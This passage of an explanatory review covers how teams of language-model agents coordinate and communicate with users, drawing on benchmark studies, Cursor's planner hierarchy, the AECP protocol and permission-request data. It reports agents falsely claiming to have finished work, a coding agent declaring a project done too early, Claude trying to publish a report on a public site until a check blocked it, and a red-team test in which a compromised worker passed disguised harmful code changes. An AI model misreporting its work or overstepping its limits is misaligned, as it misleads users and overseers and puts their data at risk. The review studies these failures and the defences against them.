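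Some of the failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Du and colleagues audited CooperBench and concluded that 183 of its 652 tasks are flawed because the hidden tests require something that the task description leaves open or contradicts. In one task, the description names a parameter `compress`, but the test uses `compression`. In another, the description requires error handling, but the test accepts only the exact words "Editing failed".

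Du and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since they were testing their own system for enforcing team rules. Before the exclusions, their system scored half a point below the GPT-5.5 teams with a leader, and afterwards it was 4.7 points ahead. It also ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rules themselves. But many of the flaws are easy to confirm, and excluding the flawed tasks widened the coordination gap from 5 points to 7. On the 469 remaining tasks, a single GPT-5.5 agent scored 66% and a pair with shared Git scored 59%.

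CooperBench gives its agents clear tasks and checks their work, which most teams can't count on. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of complete multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups. The groups are faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles or no clear rule for when to stop; misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent has said; and poor checking of the result. CooperBench's three causes of failure all resemble the second group, so better teammates would still leave the other two to fix.

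Khatua and colleagues mainly blame the models themselves. They argue that imposing a structure on agents hides the coordination problem instead of solving it. Their best evidence is that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. The people were isolated too, so isolation can't be the whole explanation.

The human score of nine in ten is hard to reconcile with the audit, though, if 28% of the tasks really require something that the description doesn't settle. Perhaps the human sample contained few flawed tasks, or perhaps experienced developers are good at guessing what a test will check. The agents' score of three in ten also understates what agents can do now, since GPT-5.5 teams with a lead scored twice that.

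Isolation seems to create most of the difficulty, and the models lack the habits that people use to get around it. The maze results support this, since one good opening message helped weak models a lot. It is unclear whether the newest models have picked up these habits. Rerunning the January experiment with them, using only messages and leaving out the flawed tasks, would test this.

The answer may not matter much to a company that runs all its own agents, because it can give a job to one agent, have its agents take turns, or let them share files. A traveller's agent and a hotel's agent don't have those options, because A2A is designed to keep each side's workspace private. They will have to rely on messages, and pairs of agents did worst when they worked that way.

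## How teams of agents are organised to share what they know

A company that runs all its own agents can decide which of them talk to each other and where they record what they learn. On the Beijing trip, those decisions determine whether the hotel agent is told about a midnight landing in time to look for a hotel with late check-in.

### Four ways to pass on a fact

News of the midnight landing would travel differently in each of the four basic arrangements:

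- *Independent agents.* Each agent works alone, and a program or another model combines their results at the end. The hotel agent never hears about the landing. Unless the final step compares the two bookings, the traveller may arrive to find the front desk closed.
- *An orchestrator with workers.* The orchestrator divides the job and assigns the parts. The flight agent reports the landing time to the orchestrator, which has to notice that it affects the hotel and send the hotel agent new instructions.
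- *Peers.* The flight agent messages the hotel agent directly, so no agent in between can drop the fact. But the flight agent has to realise that the hotel agent needs it.
- *Shared files or records.* The flight agent writes the landing time in a shared itinerary. It doesn't have to know who needs the information, but the hotel agent has to read the itinerary before it books, and two agents may try to change the same entry at once.

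The choice between peers and an orchestrator matters more as teams grow. A hundred peers form 4,950 pairs, any of which might need to talk, whereas an orchestrator with 99 workers has only 99 links. But everything the workers need to tell each other has to pass through the orchestrator and fit in its context.

### Which jobs gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent teams, a final step joined the agents' answers without comparing them. In another kind of team, peers debated in rounds until they reached a consensus. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator checked the workers' output and could send them back for another round. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let workers message each other. None of the teams relied on shared files.

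The researchers ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five arrangements on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. Each configuration had about the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

| | One agent | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
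| Turns per attempt | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Average success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Overhead here means the extra turns a team takes compared with one agent. Not all of it comes from messages, since independent agents send each other none and still have an overhead of 58%.

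The effect of using a team varies greatly between tasks, even though teams look almost pointless on average. The last two columns of the next table give the change relative to a single agent's score, so +81% means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | One agent's score | Independent team | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
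| Running a computer from the command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

Peers did best at searching the web (+9%) and at office tasks (+6%).

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One agent could read the regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third could study the effect on operations, before an orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, the orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, had a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and by then the team had used much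 of its budget on messages.

Tran and Kiela found something similar with questions that require a chain of several facts. They compared a single agent with five team designs, giving each the same thinking budget. The single agent did best, or was statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for any useful reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for this is mixed. A team of peers did better than a single agent at office tasks, even though the single agent already scored 63%, and a team with an orchestrator did worse than a single agent at command-line tasks, even though the single agent scored only 34%. In their statistical model, the effect was no longer significant once they accounted for the data coming from only six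 benchmarks. Whether a job splits into parts that agents can work on separately seems like a better guide.

The full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 54% for a model that used only the agents' capability. The full model was much worse at predicting actual scores, explaining only 37% of the variation.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 for a team of ten. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little of the budget left for reasoning. But this limit comes from the fixed budget. With a budget a thousand times larger, you can run a much larger team, as Cursor and OpenAI have done.

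### How errors add up

Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, based on the extra work that errors seemed to cause in the agents' transcripts. These factors don't measure how much more often the teams failed. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate of 53.4%. The factor also didn't significantly predict success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

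The same study provides better evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Independent agents overlooked a previously established fact in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in teams with an orchestrator.

Checking can matter a lot because small chances of error in each part of a job can add up to a large chance that the whole is faulty. Suppose a job has ten parts, each with an independent 0.05 probability of being wrong, and one wrong part spoils the whole. The probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the whole is faulty about 40% of the time.

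If a checker catches 80% of the wrong parts and the agents then fix them, each part is still wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The whole is faulty with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. Without a checker, the agents would have to make a fifth as many mistakes to do as well.

This assumes that errors are independent of each other and of the checker's blind spots. The second assumption is the more fragile. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for what happens when it fails. Let p be the probability that a part is wrong, q the probability that the checker would miss an error in it, and ρ the correlation between the two. Then the probability that a part is wrong and gets through is

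pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, a correlation of zero gives the 0.01 used above. At a correlation of 0.2, the probability rises to 0.027 and the whole is faulty 24% of the time. At a correlation of about 0.46, the checker misses every error the agents make, and the whole is faulty 40% of the time, as if there were no checker. A checker that misreads the traveller's request in the same way as the booking agents could easily have this problem.

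Errors in different parts may also be related. If one misunderstanding makes all ten parts go wrong together, the whole is faulty only 5% of the time, but then everything in it is wrong. An error in an early part can also cause errors in parts that build on it. The calculation also leaves out parts that work on their own but fail when combined, which was the main difficulty in CooperBench.

Banu points out that the software engineers John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on versions of a program that people had developed independently. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. You might expect two copies of one language model to fail together even more often.

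Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports more encouraging results in Yan (2026), *Multi-Agents*. It says that a reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and that about 58% of these are severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan's explanation is that the reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and that its context is short, whereas the coding agent's context may have filled up over hours of work. So a second copy of the same model can be a useful checker if it starts from different information. But without knowing how many bugs the reviewer misses, we can't tell how close it comes to being an independent check.

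When several agents do the *same* part, voting can replace the checker. If three agents each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority will be wrong together less than 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues' independent teams didn't get this benefit, because nothing compared their agents' answers.

### From equal agents to planners and workers

The company Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried several arrangements while its agents were building a web browser from scratch. Fortune (2026) described the result in January as an "orchestra" of agents. The engineer who started the project, Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and later Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, explained how they got there:

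1. *Equal agents with a shared file.* Each agent looked in the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Removing the locks helped with the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems.
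2. *Separate roles.* A planner wrote a plan, and an executor took charge of it and gave tasks to workers. A judge then decided whether to start another round. This solved many of the problems, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change partway through.
3. *One agent in charge of everything.* The executor took over the planning, and Cursor removed the judge. The executor then had too many jobs at once. It stopped agents for no apparent reason, did work itself and declared the project finished too early.
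4. *A tree of planners.* A root planner owns the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can do the same in turn. Workers each take one task and a copy of the code, and they don't communicate with other workers or with any planner while they work. When a worker finishes, it writes a single report, which the system sends to the planner that requested the task.

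The report covers what the worker did, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the plan. A discovery can therefore affect other workers' tasks, but only if a planner reads about it and changes what it asks for next. The system ran for a week without human help and recorded about 1,000 code changes per hour at its peak.

Cursor found that too much checking could also be a problem. At one stage an "integrator" agent had to approve all the work, and hundreds of workers waited for it. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, one typo could stop everything while many agents tried to fix it at once. It got more done by tolerating a small, steady number of errors and cleaning them up before a release. The arithmetic above doesn't include the time or work that checking takes.

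In July 2026 Cursor compared its old system with a new one on another task, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Lin reported in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the old system's planners often built the same thing twice without knowing it. In the new system, planners record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to its document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them. Agents also keep a short guide to whatever has surprised them, and the harness gives it to every new agent.

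After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden set of tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. The difference was clearest with the model Grok 4.5. The old system produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits before Cursor paused it in its second hour, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

Cursor made many changes at once, including a new version-control system and several layers of reviewers that each saw different information, so it's hard to tell which were responsible for the gain. Cursor also has an interest in the result because it sells coding agents. It graded its single-agent runs too informally to compare them with the teams. But the two systems used the same models and had the same time, so the gain came from how the agents were organised and the software around them.

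Cursor saved a lot of money by using a strong model to plan and a cheap one to carry out the tasks. The workers cost $411 in one such run, compared with $9,373 when GPT-5.5 filled both roles. Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite for web searches, where strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. This may be because a planner can spell out a programming task in detail, while a worker searching the web has to judge each page it finds.

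Yan is more sceptical about large teams. He argues that projects like the browser have a simple, checkable measure of success that most real software lacks. Cognition gets its best results when only one agent changes the code and the others advise it. For larger jobs, it also uses a manager that divides the work among other agents. These agents often act as if they share information when they don't, and they rarely pass on discoveries to the team. Yan and Lin do agree that large groups of equal agents work badly without some structure.

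### Records that the harness can check

Even when a message contains the right information, the agent that receives it may not use it well. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* tested a small Qwen model with a limited view of a task. A short message from a larger Qwen model raised its accuracy from 63% to 78% on a benchmark for finding relevant code. On a tool-use benchmark, the same kind of message lowered its accuracy from 89% to 65%. Sometimes a model correctly identified what it should work on but still took the wrong action.

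One response is to have the harness handle some of the coordination. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, which prevents programming agents from sending each other free-form messages. A leader divides the program into modules and assigns them to workers, who communicate only through two types of artifact.

A *Knowledge Artifact* records a finding and the code it applies to. Suppose worker A discovers that a function called `getUserProfile` returns nothing if the user doesn't exist. It records this and can attach a short test to prove it. The harness runs the test and rejects the finding if the test fails. When worker B later opens the code for that function, the harness shows B the finding, so A doesn't have to guess who will need it and B doesn't have to remember an earlier message.

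A *Contract Artifact* records what other modules can rely on, such as a function's name, its inputs and what it returns. The harness uses it in three ways:

- It creates a placeholder for the function, so that other workers can write code that refers to it before it exists.
- When the worker submits the real function, the harness compares it with the contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove.
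- If the contract changes, the harness notifies every worker that has registered as depending on it. They can't finish until they have read the new version, though they still have to adapt their own code.

This check addresses the broken promises described in the previous section, because other agents no longer have to trust a worker's claim that a function has the agreed form. However, the check doesn't run the code, so a currency converter with the right name and inputs would pass even if it used the wrong exchange rate. Findings without a test also remain available to other agents, labelled as unchecked.

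Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks that involve building software from a written description, using teams with three workers. On average, AECP teams passed 52.1% of the hidden tests and single agents passed 47.1%, a relative gain of 10.6%. AECP teams passed 28.2% more tests than teams that used free-form messages, which implies that the free-form teams passed only about 41%, fewer than a single agent. AECP teams also finished 16.5% faster than the free-form teams.

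AECP used 46% more tokens than a single agent and didn't always score higher. With Claude Opus 4.8, it scored below a single agent on one benchmark (0.70 against 0.71) and above it on another (0.68 against 0.65). In a run with Opus 4.6, a single agent did best on the easy tasks and AECP did best on the hard ones. When the leader could choose the size of its team, it used only one worker for 39 of 104 tasks. This cut the average time by 19% without lowering the average score.

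The free-message teams used the same plans and division of work as the AECP teams, so the comparison is a fair test of AECP as a whole. But it can't separate the effect of removing free-form messages from the effect of adding the harness's checks. Most of the benefit could come from the checks, in which case a team with both the checks and free-form messages might do even better. The checks and the delivery of findings both had some effect. In a sample of the runs, the harness rejected 16% of submissions for breaking a contract, and workers used about 36% of the findings it delivered.

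Xue and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker controls one of the workers. In 20 cases, they told the compromised worker to pass on a harmful code change, disguised as a compatibility requirement. With free-form messages, the instruction reached another worker in 19 cases, and another worker carried it out in 8. With AECP, both figures fell to zero.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the compromised worker tried to send a message and AECP has no messages. Xue and colleagues point out that they didn't test malicious instructions hidden in artifacts or in the shared code. A Knowledge Artifact contains a sentence or two of ordinary text, which the harness delivers to other workers just as they open the relevant file, so an attacker who knew about AECP would presumably try artifacts first.

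### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest team of agents whose work a company has described publicly solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that a smoothly moving fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that its speed can grow without limit. Agents could search a stored copy of the internet and run code, but they could message only agents in their own group. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once.

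OpenAI's staff, rather than the agents themselves, carried ideas between groups. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared the staff to a bumble bee carrying pollen in the New York Times article *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. After some time, the staff used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, then put them into new prompts for other groups. The successful group received this kind of guidance.

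The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. All the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens. So they seem to have spent relatively little of their effort talking. A group of 10,000 agents has about 50 million possible pairs, so if each message went to a single agent, most pairs never exchanged one.

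The result shows that a very large team that communicates can solve an extremely hard problem. It doesn't tell us how much the communication contributed, because several other things could explain the success:

- OpenAI didn't report a comparison with agents that had the same model and budget but couldn't send messages. With 10,000 attempts, one agent might have found the main idea alone.
- The agents had a head start. A team of nearly 100 had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.
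- OpenAI switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.
- People steered the work. Staff moved agents from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, and encouraged groups to try different approaches. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

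The transfers between groups make this especially hard to work out. If the successful group depended on an insight from another group, communication was essential, but the agents' own messages didn't carry that insight.

To separate these explanations, OpenAI could run several groups of agents with the same model, prompts and number of tokens, and turn off messages in half of the groups. It could also vary whether groups receive each other's insights. This would be extremely expensive at the scale of the Navier–Stokes run, but the Euler problem took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, so a comparison on a smaller open problem looks affordable.

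## How agents communicate with the people they work for

Somebody outside a team of agents sets its task and receives the result, however large the team is. That person and an agent can exchange five kinds of message, usually in this order: an instruction, clarifying questions, requests for permission, progress reports and a final account. The Beijing trip involved all of these except progress reports, which matter more for jobs that run for hours.

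### A goal that only one side knows

An instruction rarely contains the whole goal. "Plan me a trip to Beijing" leaves out the traveller's budget and bad knee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this situation mathematically, as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both their actions, and what the human wants, written θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and learns more by watching what the human does.

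The robot's reward depends on a parameter θ that it doesn't know, so it has a reason to learn θ. The human has a reason to teach it, because a robot that knows θ will get more reward for both of them. Both incentives come from the shared reward, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

Suppose the traveller wants either a quiet room or a cheap one, and the agent considers these equally likely. The traveller turns down a $60 room on a main road. If travellers who want quiet turn down such rooms 90% of the time, and bargain hunters do so 30% of the time, the probability that this traveller wants quiet rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Now suppose travellers know that the agent learns from their choices, so bargain hunters turn down such rooms only 10% of the time. The same refusal now raises the probability to 90%. What the agent learns from one action depends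 on the person's whole policy, including what the person would have done with a different goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this a distinctive feature of assistance games.

Because θ is the only thing hidden from the robot, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a planning problem with a single decision-maker. The general team problem that Bernstein and colleagues studied does not allow this reduction. Early work still typically covered ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), whose own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) deals with a human and an assistant that share no language and must learn to communicate from each other's actions.

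The assistance-game model is weak in assuming that the human knows θ, their own preferences. A traveller may have no opinion about hotels without lifts until an agent asks. Developers also don't generally build language-model agents by solving assistance games, so the model is more useful as a standard for how an agent should behave than as a description of how agents work.

### When a question is worth asking

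Suppose a wrong guess costs 10 and a question costs 1, counting the user's time and the delay. An agent that is 70% sure of its reading loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average if it guesses, so it should ask. An agent that is 95% sure loses only 0.5 by guessing, so it should go ahead. In general, an agent that is right with probability p should ask if

(1 − p)C > q

where C is the cost of a mistake and q is the cost of a question. With these costs, the break-even point is 90%.

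This assumes that the answer resolves the agent's uncertainty. If a question has only a probability r of getting a useful answer, the condition becomes r(1 − p)C > q, and the agent that is 70% sure should ask only if the chance of a useful answer is more than one in three. Many questions might not meet that threshold. In *PersonaCUABench*, over half of the questions were about something the user had already said.

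The rule also depends on the agent knowing how likely it is to be right. If it is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time, it will guess and lose 3 per task on average, when it would have lost only 1 by asking. If it is 70% sure but right 95% of the time, it will ask and lose 1, when it would have lost 0.5 on average by guessing. With these numbers, overconfidence wastes four times as much as underconfidence (2 per task against 0.5).

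Irreversible mistakes change the calculation more. If the agent books the wrong room and can cancel it, the loss is the trouble of cancelling. If the room is non-refundable, the loss might be 100 instead of 10. The break-even point then rises to 99%, and the agent that is 95% sure should ask after all, because its expected loss from guessing is now 5. But it is hard to tell whether an agent is 99.5% or 98% reliable, and here that difference decides whether it should ask. A fixed rule, such as always getting approval before a non-refundable purchase, avoids relying on the agent's estimate.

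### How well agents ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured what questions are worth in programming. They took 500 reports of real problems from 12 Python projects and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with most of the detail missing. Agents tried to fix the problem in three conditions:

- They had the full report.
- They had only the vague report and couldn't ask anything.
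- They had the vague report and had to question a simulated user, who had the full report and knew which files needed changing.

Every model did significantly better when it asked questions, scoring up to 74% higher than with the vague report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full reports, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

In a second experiment, the agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask. They received full and vague reports at random, with prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. In each cell, the first figure is how often the agent failed to ask about a vague report, and the second is how often it asked about a full one:

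| | Told it may ask | Told to check that everything is clear | Told that asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

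Claude Sonnet 4 with the strongest prompt was the most accurate, but accuracy treats asking unnecessarily and failing to ask when necessary as equally bad. Suppose instead that each round of questions adds 1 penalty point and each failure to ask when necessary adds 10. Over 100 tasks, half of them vague, Claude Sonnet 4 would get about 133 points and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the middle prompt about 103. An agent that always asked would get 100, which is lower than anything in the table. If half of the failures to ask did no harm, however, both Claude models would do better than an agent that always asks.

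The models also differed in the questions they asked. Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0, yet they obtained about the same amount of information. Claude explored the code first and asked only about things it couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that someone reporting a problem wouldn't know. Qwen did slightly worse when the user told it which files to change, and sometimes searched for those files anyway.

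Real users are probably less patient than the simulated one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that vague reports from real people contain more error messages and snippets of code than the vague versions GPT-4o wrote, so the gain from asking may be smaller in practice. In later work, *ClarEval* (2026) separately tests what happens when a programming task lacks a goal, lacks a constraint or uses vague terms, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to generate better questions that place less burden on the user.

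Newer models still ask too seldom, as the *PersonaCUABench* results showed.

Data from real use look somewhat better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A separate analysis of 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions gave these as the most common reasons:

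| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
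| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude did the sorting itself, and the data come from one product used mostly by programmers. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude also seems to miss some questions it could have asked, since users most often interrupted it to supply missing context.

### Guiding a user who also acts

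Sometimes an agent needs the user to do something as well as answer questions. Barres and Dong built τ²-bench to test this with simulated customers of a phone company. The agent can look up a customer's account and enable roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode. Each of the 114 tasks combines two to nine faults, and a task counts as solved only if the phone works at the end.

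GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the standard version. When it controlled the phone itself, with no customer involved, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher. For o4-mini, the difference was 25 points. In a third version, the agent received a complete list of the necessary steps and only had to carry them out with the customer. Both models did better than in the standard version, so working out the solution was also part of the difficulty.

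Communication explains only part of the gap between working alone and guiding a customer. The agent that worked alone also received a summary of the problem and the criteria for success, while the agent guiding a customer had to get the details from the customer. The simulated customer also caused some of the failures. In a check of 50 conversations, it made mistakes in 16%, and in 6% the mistake made the task impossible.

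Agents did better with a simulated 41-year-old office administrator who knew the basics than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who used a phone mainly for calls and texts. When the simulated customer had no description, agents did no better than with the librarian, and sometimes worse. All the models tested date from early 2025, so the results are better evidence of where agents have difficulty than of how well today's agents perform.

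### Why people stop reading permission requests

A permission request protects the user only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to run a command or take another action. Careful users could also approve that many, since most commands are harmless.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

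Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Since August 2026, this check has replaced most permission requests in Claude Code by default on several plans. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if it can't make progress.

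The testers would have added little to the automated check. They caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers were working in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and people may read more carefully when a command could delete their own database.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But people who keep manual approval may do different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

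People seem to engage with some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they are reading the plan. A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code in the middle of a job.

This suggests that agents should ask for approval only when it matters. In its February data, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. An agent that asked only before those actions would ask about once every 125 actions. The request in November's flight demonstration was a good model because the traveller had a specific flight at an exact price to approve.

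### Progress reports and the final account

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and this rises to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes these changes to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step.

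People can oversee an agent only if they can see what it is doing. Most of Claude Code's turns last under a minute, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Nobody will watch every step of a job that long, so a useful progress report has to pick out what has changed since the user last agreed to something.

In one of Anthropic's own examples, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. "Uploading the report" would have been an accurate progress report at that moment, but it would have left out the fact the user needed, which was that the site was public. If the upload had gone through, "I've shared the report" would also have been accurate and left out the same fact.

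An agent's final account of its work can also be false. In CooperBench, one agent told its partner it had done work it hadn't, and in *Empty Commitments*, small models made similar false claims to users. τ²-bench tests the phone instead of relying on the agent's report, but a traveller can't easily inspect an airline's database.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks. If it reports success every time, the user learns nothing from its reports, and each one is only 90% likely to be true. If it admits half of its failures, about 95% of its reports of success are true (0.90 / 0.95). If it admits nine in ten, about 99% are. An agent that admits its failures therefore saves its user a lot of checking, even if it fails just as often.

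An honest agent can still be wrong. The agents in *AM-Bench* that broke a constraint nobody had told them about had no sign of a problem, so they would have reported success in good faith. The harness can guard against false claims by copying the reservation number straight from the booking system into the report, but this doesn't show whether the booking suits the traveller. The agent should therefore list its assumptions, such as "I assumed you don't need a lift", while the traveller still has time to cancel. It should also report problems that nobody asked about. A later section covers agents that alerted nobody to unauthorised activity.

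### People who didn't set the task

Agents also have to deal with people who aren't their principals but whose instructions still count. The same problem is easy to see in driverless cars, though they aren't language-model agents.

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area while debris was cleared from the road, a procedure called a traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a driverless Waymo car reached the line of stopped vehicles, edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap with their cars, one of which swerved into it, and the Waymo went back to waiting with the other vehicles. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

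On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, a day after three of them entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. The regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A car can apparently be bad at understanding the police even if it is very good at driving, since Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

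In an assistance game, only the principal's goal counts, and the police officers are just part of the environment. A passenger who asks the car to go home doesn't also tell it to obey the police, so the car has to infer that it should, or its developers have to build that in as a rule.

The officers' message was also harder to read than a red light, which every licensed driver understands. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that he or she had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California. But when police cars with flashing lights swerved across the road ahead, Hogan slowed down and stayed behind them. Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for driverless cars.

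The car couldn't easily ask the officers what they meant, but it could wait. Waiting would take a few minutes, while driving onto a road that workers believe is closed could kill someone, so by the earlier calculation the car should wait unless it is almost certain that it is allowed to pass. But waiting can also be dangerous or disruptive. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, notes that Waymo cars have also stopped at intersections during a power cut and got stuck at railway crossings.

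A second problem involved police directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall after a collision in which one of its cars had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals and reports that the recall covered the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. A car told to stop should stay stopped until the officer withdraws the order, even if it can no longer see the officer. Similarly, an agent booking a trip needs to remember that the traveller asked for a lift, because the request still applies after the harness summarises the conversation and omits it.

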